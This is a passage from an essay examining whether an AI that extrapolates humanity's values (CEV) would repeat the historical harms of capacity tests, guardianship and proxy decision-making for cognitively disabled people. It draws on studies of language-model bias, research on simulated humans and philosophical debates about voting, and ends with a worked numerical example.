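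Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, consider a tool that would look forward instead of back and predict what a child will want later in life. They start from the case of Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure who refused a transplant at 12. She later changed her mind, had the operation, and said at 18 that she was glad. If doctors could have reliably predicted this, they would have had a reason to keep urging her to accept.

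Wilkinson and colleagues think such a tool would be most useful for children who can already take some part in decisions. They do not think it could support substituted judgment in the way adult tools might, because the child has never held the future wish it predicts. A treatment can also change what the child later wants, so a prediction may come true only because somebody acted on it. For babies, and for older children with severe cognitive disabilities, they keep the usual principle that decisions should follow the child's best interests.

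Most babies will grow up to have opinions that the tool could try to predict. Someone with a severe lifelong disability may never have the capacity to judge the decision, before or after it is made. CEV would have to extrapolate that person's judgment, and nobody could check the result against what the person said at 18 or any other age.

Funer and Hempeler would put more of the effort into digital tools that help people record their own wishes while they still can. They argue that a written instruction is better evidence than a prediction and has a different moral standing, because writing it is a choice. With these tools, fewer people with dementia would need relatives to guess their wishes. The tools would not help people who have never had capacity. Funer and Hempeler, like Wilkinson and colleagues, leave those people to the best-interests standard. The same approach could help some people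 whom others wrongly believe to be incapable. For example, an app could explain a choice in pictures and accept an answer by eye movement, so nobody would have to predict what those people wanted.

### How language models portray disabled people

If a predictor lacks information about a person, it may fall back on what its training data suggest about people with the same disability. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, studied what that might look like by asking three models, Mixtral, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to imagine being a disabled person and write a social media post. The instructions combined six descriptions, such as "a person with blindness", with six topics, such as the day's activities. Each model wrote 360 such posts, plus 360 as a person with no stated disability. The researchers compared the models' posts with Reddit posts by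 disabled people, using software that classified each post's emotions and looked for signs of depression.

The posts that models wrote while posing as disabled people were far more cheerful than disabled people's own posts on Reddit, which often described serious difficulties. The models tended to leave these difficulties out or turn them into uplifting stories. They also wrote less about careers and entertainment when posing as disabled people than when they were not. Part of the difference in mood may be because people often go to Reddit for advice when something is wrong. That would not explain the difference in topics, since that comparison used only the models' posts.

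Other research found the opposite bias. Bombieri and colleagues describe a study in which models filled in questionnaires as disabled people. The answers described people with less education, lower incomes and less satisfaction with life, in line with common stereotypes. A model might therefore overestimate a disabled person's happiness in one task and underestimate it in another, so developers could not fix the problem by making every answer slightly more negative.

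The Reddit study covered autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression and disability in general. It did not include intellectual disability or dementia, and it could not have included people who do not write. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, studied a system that lets designers chat with an imaginary person with Down syndrome. They interviewed ten carers and professionals, who found that stereotypes could come from the training data, the tone of the answers and the design of the screen. Nobody with Down syndrome took part, although many of them can say whether a portrait of them is fair. Wu and colleagues justify using carers partly by calling them a "reliable and nuanced proxy" for people who cannot give feedback, but the experiments on relatives do not support that description.

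They also built a detector for stereotyped sentences, which scored 99% on those about Down syndrome. But the researchers wrote only 30 example sentences and used GPT-4 to generate 500 more, so the test sentences were probably very similar to the ones the detector was trained on. It might do much worse on stereotypes the researchers didn't think of.

Research on dementia has mostly tested whether simulated patients seem realistic. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026), 14 people with experience of dementia care rated 112 responses from a simulated patient and found them moderately to highly plausible overall. *DemMA* (2026) used other language models and human experts as judges. *LETGAMES* (2026) tested memory-training games on GPT-4o and five healthy people with doctorates, who stood in for patients. This may be good enough for training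 nurses or trying out a game. But many experienced teachers found facilitated communication plausible too, and none of these ratings shows whether a simulation could predict what a particular person with dementia wants.

### Simulated people compared with real ones

Two studies from 2026 compared simulated people with real ones. Neither recruited a group of people with cognitive disabilities, but both found errors that could matter for them.

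In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can imitate people who reason less carefully. They gave 473 adults in Britain and the United States personality questionnaires and two short sets of trick questions. One question asks how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people calculate 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. The researchers told four models to answer as 471 people, using descriptions that included each person's personality traits and a level of reflection from 0 to 4.

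The models matched people well on the questionnaires, as expected, since the instructions specified their traits. They were much worse at reproducing people's mistakes. In all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, all the simulated people, even those with the lowest level of reflection, got every trick question right. In single runs with Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, between 49% and 85% of simulated people got full marks on a set of questions, compared with fewer than 10% of the real people. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern of mistakes, so the problem varies between models and may shrink.

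The participants were ordinary adults, whose differences in reasoning are small compared with the effects of severe dementia. Still, a model that cannot imitate a modest difference in reasoning may be even less able to imitate a large one. It could describe a woman's disability correctly and then predict her choices as if she did not have it. An AI that extrapolates people's wishes is meant to add reasoning ability, but it needs to start from an accurate picture of each person to extrapolate that person's own wishes.

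Developers often measure how well an AI agent handles customer service by having a second language model play the customer. To test these simulated customers, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent but recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. Each person completed four of 18 tasks, such as returning an order. The researchers chose the tasks to cover six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never completed with simulated customers to tasks it always completed.

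To measure how far the simulation was off, they took the difference between the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers at each level, ignored whether it was positive or negative, and averaged the results:

error = Σ (share of human tasks at that level × |success with real people − success with simulated people|)

For Americans, the average error was 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of real customers on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated ones, and with 39% on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated ones 60% of the time. Using a different model to simulate the customer also changed the agent's overall success rate by up to nine points.

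The error was 11.7 points for white speakers of standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation may be even less accurate for people with intellectual disabilities, who may use short sentences or lose track of a long exchange. Only a study that recruited them could measure that error. Developers who tested their simulation only on average users would not notice it.

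### A system that could model a brain

CEV assumes an AI that can learn about people from their brains, whereas most of these tests used language models that learn from text. Marchegiani's objection that some patients leave no evidence might not apply to such an AI, since a person who has never spoken still has a brain to study. GPT-4o's mistakes and the successes of today's models are therefore both weak evidence about whether a brain model would work.

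Researchers could check a brain model's predictions about the immediate likes of a woman who does not speak, just as they could check a carer's. If the model's predictions were consistently right, it would have learned something about her that did not depend on anyone's opinion of her. Researchers could also adapt the picture test for facilitated communication by giving the model a false account of her tastes, supposedly from her family, and seeing whether its predictions followed the account or her brain activity.

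Her extrapolated wishes would be much harder to check. With people who can speak, researchers could predict how learning certain facts would change someone's view, then teach them the facts and ask. They could not do this with someone who cannot understand the facts. Developers would have to assume that a method that worked for people who can speak also worked for her. That assumption may not hold, since the simulated customers in the customer service study were almost twice as inaccurate for one group of Americans as for another. If it were wrong, the same error could affect everyone like her at once.

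## Philosophical arguments for excluding, representing or supporting people who lack capacity

Philosophers have defended denying the vote to people who cannot form a political view, letting guardians vote for them, and giving them helpers to reach a decision with. Even if a proxy knew exactly what a person wanted, that would not settle whether the person should have a vote or whether the proxy may cast it. Most of the debate concerns elections, but the same positions recur in arguments about medical treatment and money.

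The hardest arguments are about a small group of people who have no awareness of themselves and cannot reason about what to do. The philosophers Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, call these cognitive limitations "radical". Few philosophers doubt that people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities have both abilities, and the three women who won the right to vote in Maine certainly did.

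### A vote as a judgment

The best case for exclusion starts from the idea that a vote expresses a judgment about one's preferences. For example, a man who loves driving may vote to close his street to cars because he thinks the children who play there matter more. Nobody could have worked out that judgment from his preferences alone. Wasserman and McMahan argue that someone with radical limitations cannot make such a judgment, even with help. They say the reason for excluding such people is that they "cannot vote at all", not that they would choose badly. A ban therefore doesn't deprive them of anything they could have used.

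The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A review of his book *Democracy and Disenfranchisement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his thought experiment of an "enfranchisement lottery". The state picks a random sample of citizens that mirrors the whole electorate, gives them briefing papers, discussions and interviews with experts, and lets only them vote. Those not picked cannot complain of discrimination, because the choice was random, and the voters would be better informed. López-Guerra concludes that nobody has a basic moral right to vote and that people can object only to being excluded unfairly.

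He mostly uses this conclusion to argue for giving more people the vote. In a country where nearly every adult can vote, he thinks it unfair to exclude the many children and people with mental disabilities who can understand the significance of voting. By the same reasoning, a person for whom voting could never have any significance is not wronged by going without the vote, because they miss no benefit they could have experienced or status they could have cared about.

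This argument would exclude far fewer people than most American states do, but it needs a line between those who understand the significance of voting and those who don't. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews wanted López-Guerra to say more about what that understanding involves. In the Alzheimer's study, several people with severe dementia could choose a candidate but could not explain an election well. An official who wanted to exclude only people with no judgment at all would have to decide whether those choices counted as judgments.

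Another argument for exclusion is that it protects the equality of everyone else's votes. In a doctoral thesis, the philosopher Attila Mráz argued that political equality requires states to avoid an excessive risk of people voting without sufficiently independent judgment. If a carer decides how a disabled man votes, the carer in effect has two votes, one more than each of the neighbours. Mráz later took up a puzzle this creates. If people have the vote because they are political equals, and children lack it because they lack capacity, it is hard to explain why adults who lack capacity should have it. *Disenfranchisement and the Capacity/Equality Puzzle* (2020) tries to justify excluding children but not disabled adults.

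### The slide and the insult

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends equal political rights in *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities* (2009). She thinks that any reason for excluding people with the most severe impairments would also justify excluding docile or ignorant voters. Many voters defer to other people or know nothing about the candidates, and democracies still let them vote. Democracies also rejected John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes.

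Wasserman and McMahan reply that an ignorant voter still makes a decision, whereas a person with radical limitations makes none. This difference stops the slide in theory, but someone has to apply it, and legislators and officials have stretched such categories before, until sterilization laws reached people as capable as Carrie Buck. The slide is therefore a stronger objection to having officials run a test than to the philosophers' distinction.

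Better tests might reduce mistakes. In *Capacity Testing as a Means for Increasing Political Inclusion*, Munn argues that age limits and legal bars on people with cognitive disabilities exclude some competent people, and that states must include everyone who is competent. On this argument, states may still exclude the rest. Khorasanee and Carter, in *Supported Voting*, count Munn among the philosophers who have more recently argued for including everyone.

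A voting ban may also insult people publicly, even if they could not have used the vote. Nussbaum says that when the state disqualifies people from "the most essential forms of citizenship", it means that they do not count. Anderson (2012), in *Intellectual Disability and the Human Right to Vote*, compares their exclusion with that of women and racial minorities. Mráz's thesis found even the best version of this symbolic argument fairly weak.

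Wasserman and McMahan answer by pointing to children. No country gives babies a vote or a proxy to cast one, and hardly anyone thinks this insults them. The fact that children will vote later does not explain why, because a state that made 30-year-olds wait until 50 to vote would plainly violate their rights in the meantime. So a being can have full human dignity without having a vote.

This reply supports giving every adult the right to vote, but it doesn't show that a proxy should exercise that right. Everyone has been a child, so an age limit doesn't single out one class of people for life. A bar on adults under guardianship does, and some states wrote theirs alongside bars on paupers and criminals. But a state can avoid the insult without proxy voting if it keeps every adult on the electoral roll and accepts that some will never vote, as it already does with many other citizens.

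### Guardians who vote for someone else

Nussbaum thinks an unused right is not enough, because nobody would be weighing the person's interests. This concern also underlies her criticism of the influential political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles free and equal people would agree to live by, and assumed that they would all be "fully cooperating" members of society over a complete life. He left disability for legislators to deal with later. In a passage quoted in *More untimely stuff about disability* (Bérubé, 2008), Nussbaum objects that this hides how much care everybody needs at some point. She argues that a theory of justice has to account for dependence from the beginning, when basic institutions are being designed.

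Khorasanee and Carter explain that Nussbaum's voting proposal treats three groups of people differently. The first group, which includes people who read poorly or have severe anxiety, could vote now if not for stigma or a lack of practical adjustments. They need better voting arrangements. The second group has political views that only a few trusted people can understand, so a guardian would pass on their choices. The proposal is controversial because of the third group, who cannot form or communicate a coherent political view. A guardian would decide how to vote in each person's interests, much as guardians already handle property and contracts.

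If guardians voted on behalf of people who otherwise cast no vote, politicians would have a reason to care about those people. Bérubé, a literature professor whose son Jamie has Down syndrome, did not object to the idea when he responded to Nussbaum at a conference in 2008. He asked only what guardians should do about a disabled person's right to eat too many doughnuts.

The right to vote includes the right to vote badly, as Wasserman and McMahan observe, and a guardian can't responsibly vote badly on someone else's behalf. A woman may vote for a charming candidate who would leave her worse off, but her guardian may not do so for her because he has a duty to protect her interests. Nor could he easily skip an election, as many ordinary voters do.

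Even a conscientious guardian may find it hard to say what the person's interests are. Khorasanee and Carter imagine three guardians, each voting on behalf of a disabled person. One votes for more spending on disability services, and another for tax cuts that might help the whole economy, including the disabled person. The third likes the spending plans but does not trust the party to pay for them. Each has a respectable argument, so an inspector would struggle to spot a guardian who was using the second vote to serve their own interests.

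Nussbaum replies that plenty of people vote badly or under someone's influence. Khorasanee and Carter think this confuses a poor decision with a decision made by someone else, since a foolish voter still chooses for themselves. They compare the guardian to a wise monarch, who might weigh all the subjects' interests equally without making them equal citizens.

They also point out that a single vote almost never changes an election, so it does little to protect anyone's interests. But this also makes the double vote less worrying, since a dishonest guardian would gain almost nothing from it. The rest of the objection concerns the disabled person's standing as a citizen.

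Nussbaum's plan for juries shows the difficulty most clearly. A disabled person's name would stay in the pool, and if the court called it, a guardian would serve instead. Jurors have to set personal interests aside, so the guardian would use their own judgment, and Nussbaum sees no point in bringing the disabled person into the jury room. She thinks an equal chance to serve is what matters. Wasserman and McMahan answer that the person would have an equal chance of being summoned but no chance of serving. They think it more respectful to call the next name on the list.

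They also doubt that Nussbaum can limit her proposal to disabled adults. If the aim is to protect interests, the proposal would also cover wolves, which would benefit from having someone vote against politicians who support shooting them from helicopters. It would also cover a 12-year-old, who understands more than an adult with radical limitations and has at least as much at stake. Nussbaum appeals to human dignity, which might exclude the wolves but not the 12-year-old.

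Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey made a more modest proposal in 2010, which Wasserman and McMahan discuss. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also have trustees represent people who cannot judge their own interests, but they describe this as excluding those people from the right to vote, and accept that it may carry some stigma. Their description is more accurate, because the trustee protects the person's interests without carrying out any decision the person has made.

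### Building a view together with a helper

Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers want to keep the decision closer to the disabled person. They object to the assumption that people must form their idea of a good life alone. Nearly everyone relies on friends, advisers and notebooks, and Francis and Silvers argue that someone with a severe disability simply relies on other people more. A helper would watch closely what the person enjoys and resists, fit these signs together into a "personalised idea of the good", and work out how to put it into practice.

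Francis and Silvers compare the helper to an artificial leg, which does the work of a missing leg without replacing the person who walks on it. In the same way, a helper could do some or even all of a person's reasoning. To keep the helper's own ideas out, they require that the disabled person be the "sole inspiration" for the result.

Wasserman and McMahan object that inspiring something isn't the same as making it. A suit is the tailor's work, however well it fits and even if the customer said where it pinched. They argue that an action belongs to a person only if that person guides or endorses it, so moving a woman's arm in a way she enjoys does not help her to move it. With facilitated communication, it at least made sense to ask whether the disabled person had written the words, because she might have had the thoughts. But someone who cannot form a political judgment cannot be the author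 of one. Wasserman and McMahan see less of a problem for people who once had capacity, because a helper can carry out wishes they expressed earlier.

Khorasanee and Carter answer that a good tailor works with the customer, who chooses the fabric, buttons and pockets. The tailor needs to talk to the customer to get the suit right. They also deny that voters earn respect by reasoning without help. A vote shows that a citizen's voice deserves to be heard, and they think a decision made to fit that citizen can show this too.

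This is a good answer for a customer who can reply to the tailor's questions, but Wasserman and McMahan were writing about people who can't. Khorasanee and Carter concede that some people probably cannot respond to any prompt, although they doubt there are many. They say guardians of the kind Nussbaum suggests may be appropriate for these people. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many people could reach a political view with help but not alone. The tailor objection is weak for those people, and Wasserman and McMahan accept that people with milder limitations can make decisions with assistance.

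Khorasanee and Carter describe three ways a voting aide might work. The aide can explain politics as a lawyer explains the law to a client. This would suit people whose preferences, such as a love of music or compassion for animals, do not form a political view. The aide can also help a person weigh one concern against another by asking questions, an approach they suggest for some people with Down syndrome. Someone with Alzheimer's disease may have firm values but forget what the candidates have promised, so the aide could keep reminding them of the promises and discuss the arguments with them.

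The first method requires the most of the aide. It takes many steps to get from a love of music to a choice between two parties, and the more severe the impairment, the more of those steps the aide has to take. Khorasanee and Carter admit that the aide's own views may still have some influence on the choice.

Their main safeguard is that the aide should not be the person's carer. A carer has to protect the person, for example by stopping them from walking into a busy road, whereas an aide has to help them reach their own political decision, even one the aide finds objectionable or thinks is bad for them. A disabled person may also hesitate to disagree with someone who feeds and dresses them. Separating the roles gives them someone else to turn to if either relationship goes wrong. This is nearly the opposite of the Massachusetts pilot of supported decision-making, in which the supporters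 were people the participants already trusted.

The aide would also keep written notes and video recordings, which only the disabled person, the aide and an official inspector could see. Other aides would spot-check the work by reading the notes and talking to the person. In a more expensive version, several aides would each work with the person in private, then vote on whom that person would choose.

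These checks would probably catch an aide who invented conversations or ignored the person, but they would be less likely to catch an honest mistake. The facilitators who typed for autistic people were sincere, and years of video would have shown them working patiently. Agreement among several aides who worked separately would be better evidence. But Khorasanee and Carter would have the family and carers brief all of them first, so the aides might agree only because they had heard the same stories. An inspector could test for this by withholding the briefing from some of them.

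### Article 12 and its critics

Article 12 of the UN disability convention applies the idea of support to every kind of decision. It recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires governments to give them access to the support they need to use it. In *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect* (2024), the philosopher Linda Barclay notes that the text might seem to let people lose the right to decide in extremely limited circumstances. The UN committee rejected this reading in 2014, and most disability scholars agree with the committee.

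Defenders of article 12 have good reasons apart from abuse by guardians. Many people under guardianship could have made their own decisions, and people who never get to decide have no chance to get better at it, especially if this starts in childhood. Some defenders doubt that anyone, except perhaps the permanently unconscious, would be unable to make decisions with the right help.

The committee's standard for people whose wishes nobody can discover, the "best interpretation of will and preferences", changes what a decision-maker has to consider. Suppose a man loves the noisy house he shares with friends. A guardian following the best-interests standard might move him somewhere quieter for his health, but someone interpreting his wishes would have to let him stay.

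Critics object that another person is still deciding. Barclay illustrates the objection with two patients invented by the philosopher Daniel Groll. Bob and Carl both refuse a feeding tube. Bob has capacity, so the decision is his. His surgeon must treat his refusal as an order, and it would be wrong for her even to say that she had decided to respect it. Carl lacks capacity, so his surgeon makes the decision. After considering Carl's health, his refusal and the distress that forcing the tube on him would cause, the surgeon also decides against the tube.

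Barclay argues that a decision counts as supported only if the person's will has the same force as Bob's. She accepts that this is often possible even for people with profound disabilities, who can show what food, music and company they like. But some decisions go far beyond anything they have expressed. Two legal scholars who defend supported decision-making, Eilionóir Flynn and Anna Arstein-Kerslake, say that the helper should then "imagine" what the person's will might be. Barclay describes a mother who declares that her son does not believe in vaccination, and a Jehovah's Witness who says that her daughter does not want a blood transfusion, though it is hard to see how either mother could know.

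In such cases the new name can make things worse. A guardian who refuses a transfusion can be asked to defend that decision, but a helper who reports that the daughter refused it appears to have decided nothing. Barclay adds that if the daughter's abilities later improved, she could not coherently complain that the decision had not been hers. The committee's standard is therefore most useful when a person gives some evidence of their wishes, but without any such evidence it is most open to abuse.

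Barclay also thinks that claiming to know another person's mind can be disrespectful in itself. She imagines a man called Ken who speaks for his partner at work, at the doctor's and among friends, confident that he knows what she wants. His partner could resent this even if he were usually right, because he treats her inner life as simple enough for him to understand. A helper who claims to do all of a disabled person's thinking behaves like Ken, and the disabled person may have no way to dismiss the helper. Barclay would prefer the helper to admit how little they know and take responsibility for the decision.

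Barclay's most difficult example is the real case of a woman she calls Rose, who had a cognitive disability. At about 50, Rose developed severe pain and swelling in her legs, and doctors diagnosed lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. Rose was terrified of doctors and told Barclay that her legs hurt because people shot at them whenever she went out. The people around Rose explained the illness and the treatment many times, but she still refused treatment. They decided they had to respect her decision, and she died.

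Rose's carers treated her refusal as final. A guardian would have had to weigh her life against the distress of months of forced chemotherapy, which might have been unbearable. The guardian might also have decided against treatment, and Barclay does not say that the carers should have forced it on her. But given how often doctors and officials have neglected people with cognitive disabilities, Barclay thinks that treating Rose's refusal as final can express the attitude that her life was worth less, even if nobody consciously held that attitude.

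The committee's supporters could reply that Barclay relies on a finding of incapacity. Someone has to judge that Rose understood too little, and people with that power have been badly wrong before, as they were about Carrie Buck. If the law lets them override a refusal, they will sometimes override people who understood, but if it doesn't, some people will die because of a belief like Rose's. More support would reduce both kinds of error, but Barclay, who knew Rose, doubts that any amount of it would have corrected her misunderstandings.

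### Moral status and a say in decisions

A person can have strong protection without having a say. A being has moral status if others owe it certain treatment for its own sake. Many philosophers treat full moral status as a threshold above which everyone has the same basic rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives medical research as an example. Researchers may enrol a cognitively disabled person in a potentially harmful study only if that person is likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and a legal representative agrees. The person does not have to understand or decide anything to have these rights. Chimpanzees and other primates have had far weaker protection, even from painful and lethal experiments.

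Some philosophers doubt that every human being has full moral status. At the 2008 conference, McMahan argued that if killing a person is worse than killing a squirrel, something must explain the difference. If the explanation is the person's mental abilities, then killing someone who lacks those abilities is less wrong, other things being equal. He said nobody had yet given him a convincing alternative explanation.

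Bérubé answered that every attempt to remove some humans from the group with rights had ended in catastrophe, so people should have learned to include everyone born. McMahan replied that this still did not explain the difference between a person and a squirrel. He was right, but he wanted to know what gives a being its moral status, while Bérubé was proposing a rule for people who often get the answer wrong, which can be a good rule even if nobody ever finds the explanation.

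Bérubé's example of such a mistake is the philosopher Peter Singer's 1994 claim that parents could not expect a child with Down syndrome to appreciate science fiction or learn a foreign language. By 2008, Bérubé's son Jamie enjoyed *Star Wars* and could ask for goat's cheese in French. Bérubé admits that he might have believed Singer when Jamie was three. One teenager's achievements are not evidence about people with much more severe disabilities, but this case shows that even a parent can underestimate what a child will be able to do.

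Nobody has shown exactly who, if anyone, has radical limitations. The philosopher Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume that any human being does. McMahan thinks that some almost certainly do, because the brain's development can stop at any stage, including before the relevant abilities appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if he is right, it remains very uncertain whether any particular person has such limitations.

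Some arguments for equal moral status depend on a person taking part in human life, with help if necessary. Wasserman and McMahan warn that someone who had moral status only because a helper enabled them to take part would lose it when the helper left. Anyone who wants equal protection for all human beings therefore has a reason not to base it on participation.

Wasserman and McMahan conclude that human beings need not all have the same political rights, even if they all have equal moral status. Their best evidence is the case of children, but most children will grow up to vote and have parents who can vote in the meantime. A disabled adult in an institution may have no relatives and may never be able to vote, and so depends much more on courts and guardians. Carrie Buck, who was held at the Virginia Colony, depended on her guardian, Robert Shelton.

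## Does the history apply to an AI that aggregates human values?

The legal record bears on CEV only by analogy. The argument from that analogy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Courts and officials who used capacity to decide whose wishes counted often ignored or harmed the people they judged incapable.
2. Much of this harm came from the way the system worked, and not only from the prejudices of the time. Labels were unreliable, categories widened, proxies had other interests, appeals were weak, and some decisions could never be undone.
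3. An AI project that admitted people by capacity, or heard them only through proxies, would work in much the same way.
4. Such a project would therefore risk the same kinds of harm, unless it had protections that the courts lacked.

This argument is a reconstruction, and Yudkowsky did not make it. The judgments of it below are also inferences from the record, except those attributed to a named author.

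The first premise is true of many documented cases, although nobody knows what share of all cases they represent. Eugenic beliefs explain much of the sterilization record, which counts against the second premise. But guardians kept stealing from wards long after most officials had given up eugenics, so prejudice cannot be the whole explanation. Most of the doubt concerns the third premise.

### Testing the five mechanisms

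An AI that could model a brain might make far fewer mistakes than the doctor who asked Willie Mallory whether she could tie her shoes, but better measurement does not settle what should count as incapacity. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that ideas about madness have changed dramatically over time, so today's may be wrong too. An AI would apply today's ideas, including any errors in them, more consistently than doctors do.

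CEV has no entry test, but discounting muddled wishes could exclude people in the same way. Yudkowsky expects CEV to be replaced by direct voting once people "know enough, are smart enough, experienced enough, wise enough" for their decisions to match their extrapolated wishes. An adult with a lifelong intellectual disability might never reach that point, and would then remain under something like permanent guardianship while other people voted for themselves. Yudkowsky does not discuss this possibility.

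Arbital's editors are more generous about inconsistent preferences. They imagine someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these choices, but the AI could still put all three toppings on the pizza, or serve the one the person would enjoy most. The editors consider refusing to deal with the person an unhelpful response. An AI built on this approach would have no reason to discount people for being inconsistent.

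Sterilization categories widened over decades, as legislatures passed new laws and officials applied the old ones more broadly. An AI project, by contrast, would have to choose its extrapolation base before it started. Baum argues that designers cannot leave this choice to the AI, because the AI's choice would depend on whose views it consulted first. American women, for example, first got the vote through decisions made by male voters.

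A base chosen at the start cannot drift as the sterilization laws did, but it could still change before or after launch. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes designers who survey all the ethically defensible rules, work out which would give them the outcome they want, and choose that one. A capacity threshold would give such designers many defensible settings to choose from before launch. After launch, the base could change if a large enough majority can rewrite CEV's rules.

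Human proxies would have almost the same conflicts of interest as guardians have now. They would be the same relatives, care companies and public officials, with the same reasons to prefer a convenient answer. An AI proxy would not stand to inherit anything, but its developer might have interests of its own.

CEV compares badly with the courts on appeals. Carrie Buck had two appeals, which failed partly because her lawyer was on the other side. A person whose wishes CEV got wrong might have none. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers must not steer a running CEV, although they may switch it off at any time before the final launch. He also guesses that people would be worse off if the AI argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. That is a sensible reason for an AI to stay out of moral debates, but a poor one for hiding a factual mistake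 about what someone likes.

No one could undo Buck's operation, but Spain gave about 100,000 people their votes back. Yudkowsky intends exclusion from CEV to be reversible, more like losing a vote. The first version is supposed to find out what the people it includes want next, so they could later bring in anyone left out. But he also accepts that at some point the programmers must set the AI "irrevocably in motion". The people left out would have no say in whether they were let in, and by then the AI might already have changed their lives or their minds.

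### Where the analogy is weakest

A court asks whether a person has capacity because it needs a decision now, and someone else must make it if the person can't. CEV would supply missing knowledge and reasoning for everyone, so it doesn't require a capacity test. This is the most important difference between the two, because it means AI designers don't need to exclude people for incapacity as courts did, and don't have the main excuse for doing so.

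Developers could still end up relying on proxies. The AI has to interpret evidence about a person to extrapolate their wishes, and if brain data proved hard to interpret, developers would probably ask the family. Baum discusses a similar problem with animals. An AI could scan a cow's brain, but the AI's designers do not know what it is like to be a cow and would have to make sweeping assumptions about what the scan meant.

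Another reply to the analogy is that other people's wishes would protect anyone left out of the base. Arbital's editors argue that vegans would not need to seize control of CEV to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence existed, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Disabled people's families would presumably object at least as strongly to cruelty towards their relatives. Such objections could plausibly prevent outright abuse, but they would offer less protection where the majority would gain something or where relatives misjudge what the person wants.

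Moret treats past behaviour as evidence of how far such goodwill can be trusted. People have caused farm animals immense suffering for small benefits, which makes it more likely that their extrapolated wishes would neglect animals too. By the same reasoning, the sterilization laws are evidence of how majorities treat disabled people who have no say. That evidence is weaker, though. Moret expects humans to care more about other humans than about animals, and the eugenic laws rested partly on false beliefs about heredity, which an AI would correct. Even so, nobody would have to rely on goodwill if the base included everyone.

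An AI also has no use for a ward's house or savings, so the thefts common in guardianship audits would not recur in the same form, but influence over the AI would still be worth stealing. Baum's 2024 paper lists ways to bias an AI that follows society's values, such as changing who counts, changing what people value, or changing how the AI combines their views. One of its examples is forced sterilization, which many countries have used to limit the size of particular groups. American sterilization laws have already had a small effect of this kind, although nobody planned it, because CEV would count living humans and so exclude the children whom almost 70,000 sterilized people might have had.

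Honest mistakes would also remain without greed. The facilitators who typed for autistic people stole nothing, but they still replaced those people's words with their own.

### Turning an unusual mind into a typical one

Direct inclusion also has a danger. A man of 40 with a severe intellectual disability might enjoy nothing more than riding the same bus every day with his brother. The AI builds a model of his mind, then adds language, schooling and ordinary reasoning. The model now describes someone who would find the bus dull and want a career. If the AI counts that as the man's wish, it includes him in the extrapolation base but represents him by the wish of a hypothetical person.

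Yudkowsky could answer that extrapolation changes everyone beyond recognition. He imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who would need years of education before he could say how an AI should work, and today's Fred might not recognize the person he would be by then. Fred and the man on the bus therefore differ in degree, but the difference is large. Fred can already follow an argument and reject it. The AI would have to give the man on the bus the abilities he would use to judge its other additions. It could do this in many ways, and each might lead to different wishes.

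Designers face a milder version of this problem with everyone. Baum notes that they must decide whether people's idealized selves reflect alone or in groups, and for how long. More reflection does not always give a better result. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out.

Refusing to extrapolate the man's wishes at all would wrong him in a different way. He might push away a painless medicine because it looks like one that tasted foul. The AI would correct this kind of mistake for anyone else, and he would probably thank it for correcting his.

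The AI could limit the danger by extrapolating in stages and recording when each wish changes. It would add simple facts first and new mental abilities last. If the man still wanted his bus rides until the AI gave him a typical adult's education, the change came from the education. The AI could act on wishes that survived every stage, and use the later, more distant wishes only as warnings of harm. This suggestion is not part of CEV, but it resembles how Yudkowsky's rules treat distant wishes.

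Current language models pose a cruder version of the same risk. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) describes research in which models predicted the answers of majority groups better than those of minorities, and sometimes caricatured the groups they imitated. Models that had more information about each individual were more accurate and less biased. That information is hardest to get for someone who doesn't speak or write.

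### A worked example

These errors can change a result. In an invented example, a thousand people must choose between A and B. Of the 980 with no serious impairment, 485 want A and 495 want B. Of the 20 who are severely impaired, 18 want A.

Suppose each of the 20 has a proxy who is right 68% of the time. That is the average from the experiments on relatives, used here only as an illustration because nobody knows the true figure for people who cannot answer for themselves. On average, the proxies would correctly report 18 × 0.68 = 12.24 wishes for A and wrongly report another 2 × 0.32 = 0.64, for a total of 12.88 for A, leaving 7.12 for B.

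The table also includes a case where the choice matters ten times as much to the 20 as to everyone else, and the AI weights their wishes accordingly. In the last row, the proxies know nothing about the 20 and split in the same proportions as the other 980 people.

| How the 20 people count | Equal weight | Ten times the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inclusion, with every wish read correctly | A wins 503–497 | A wins 665–515 |
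| Exclusion | B wins 495–485 | B wins 495–485 |
| Proxies who are 68% accurate | B wins about 502–498 | A wins about 614–566 |
| Proxies who vote like everyone else | B wins about 505–495 | B wins about 596–584 |

If the proxies vote like everyone else, B gets 50.5% of the total, the same share as when the 20 people are left out. An AI that turned impaired minds into typical ones would have the same effect. All 20 people would be formally included, but their actual wishes would not affect the result.

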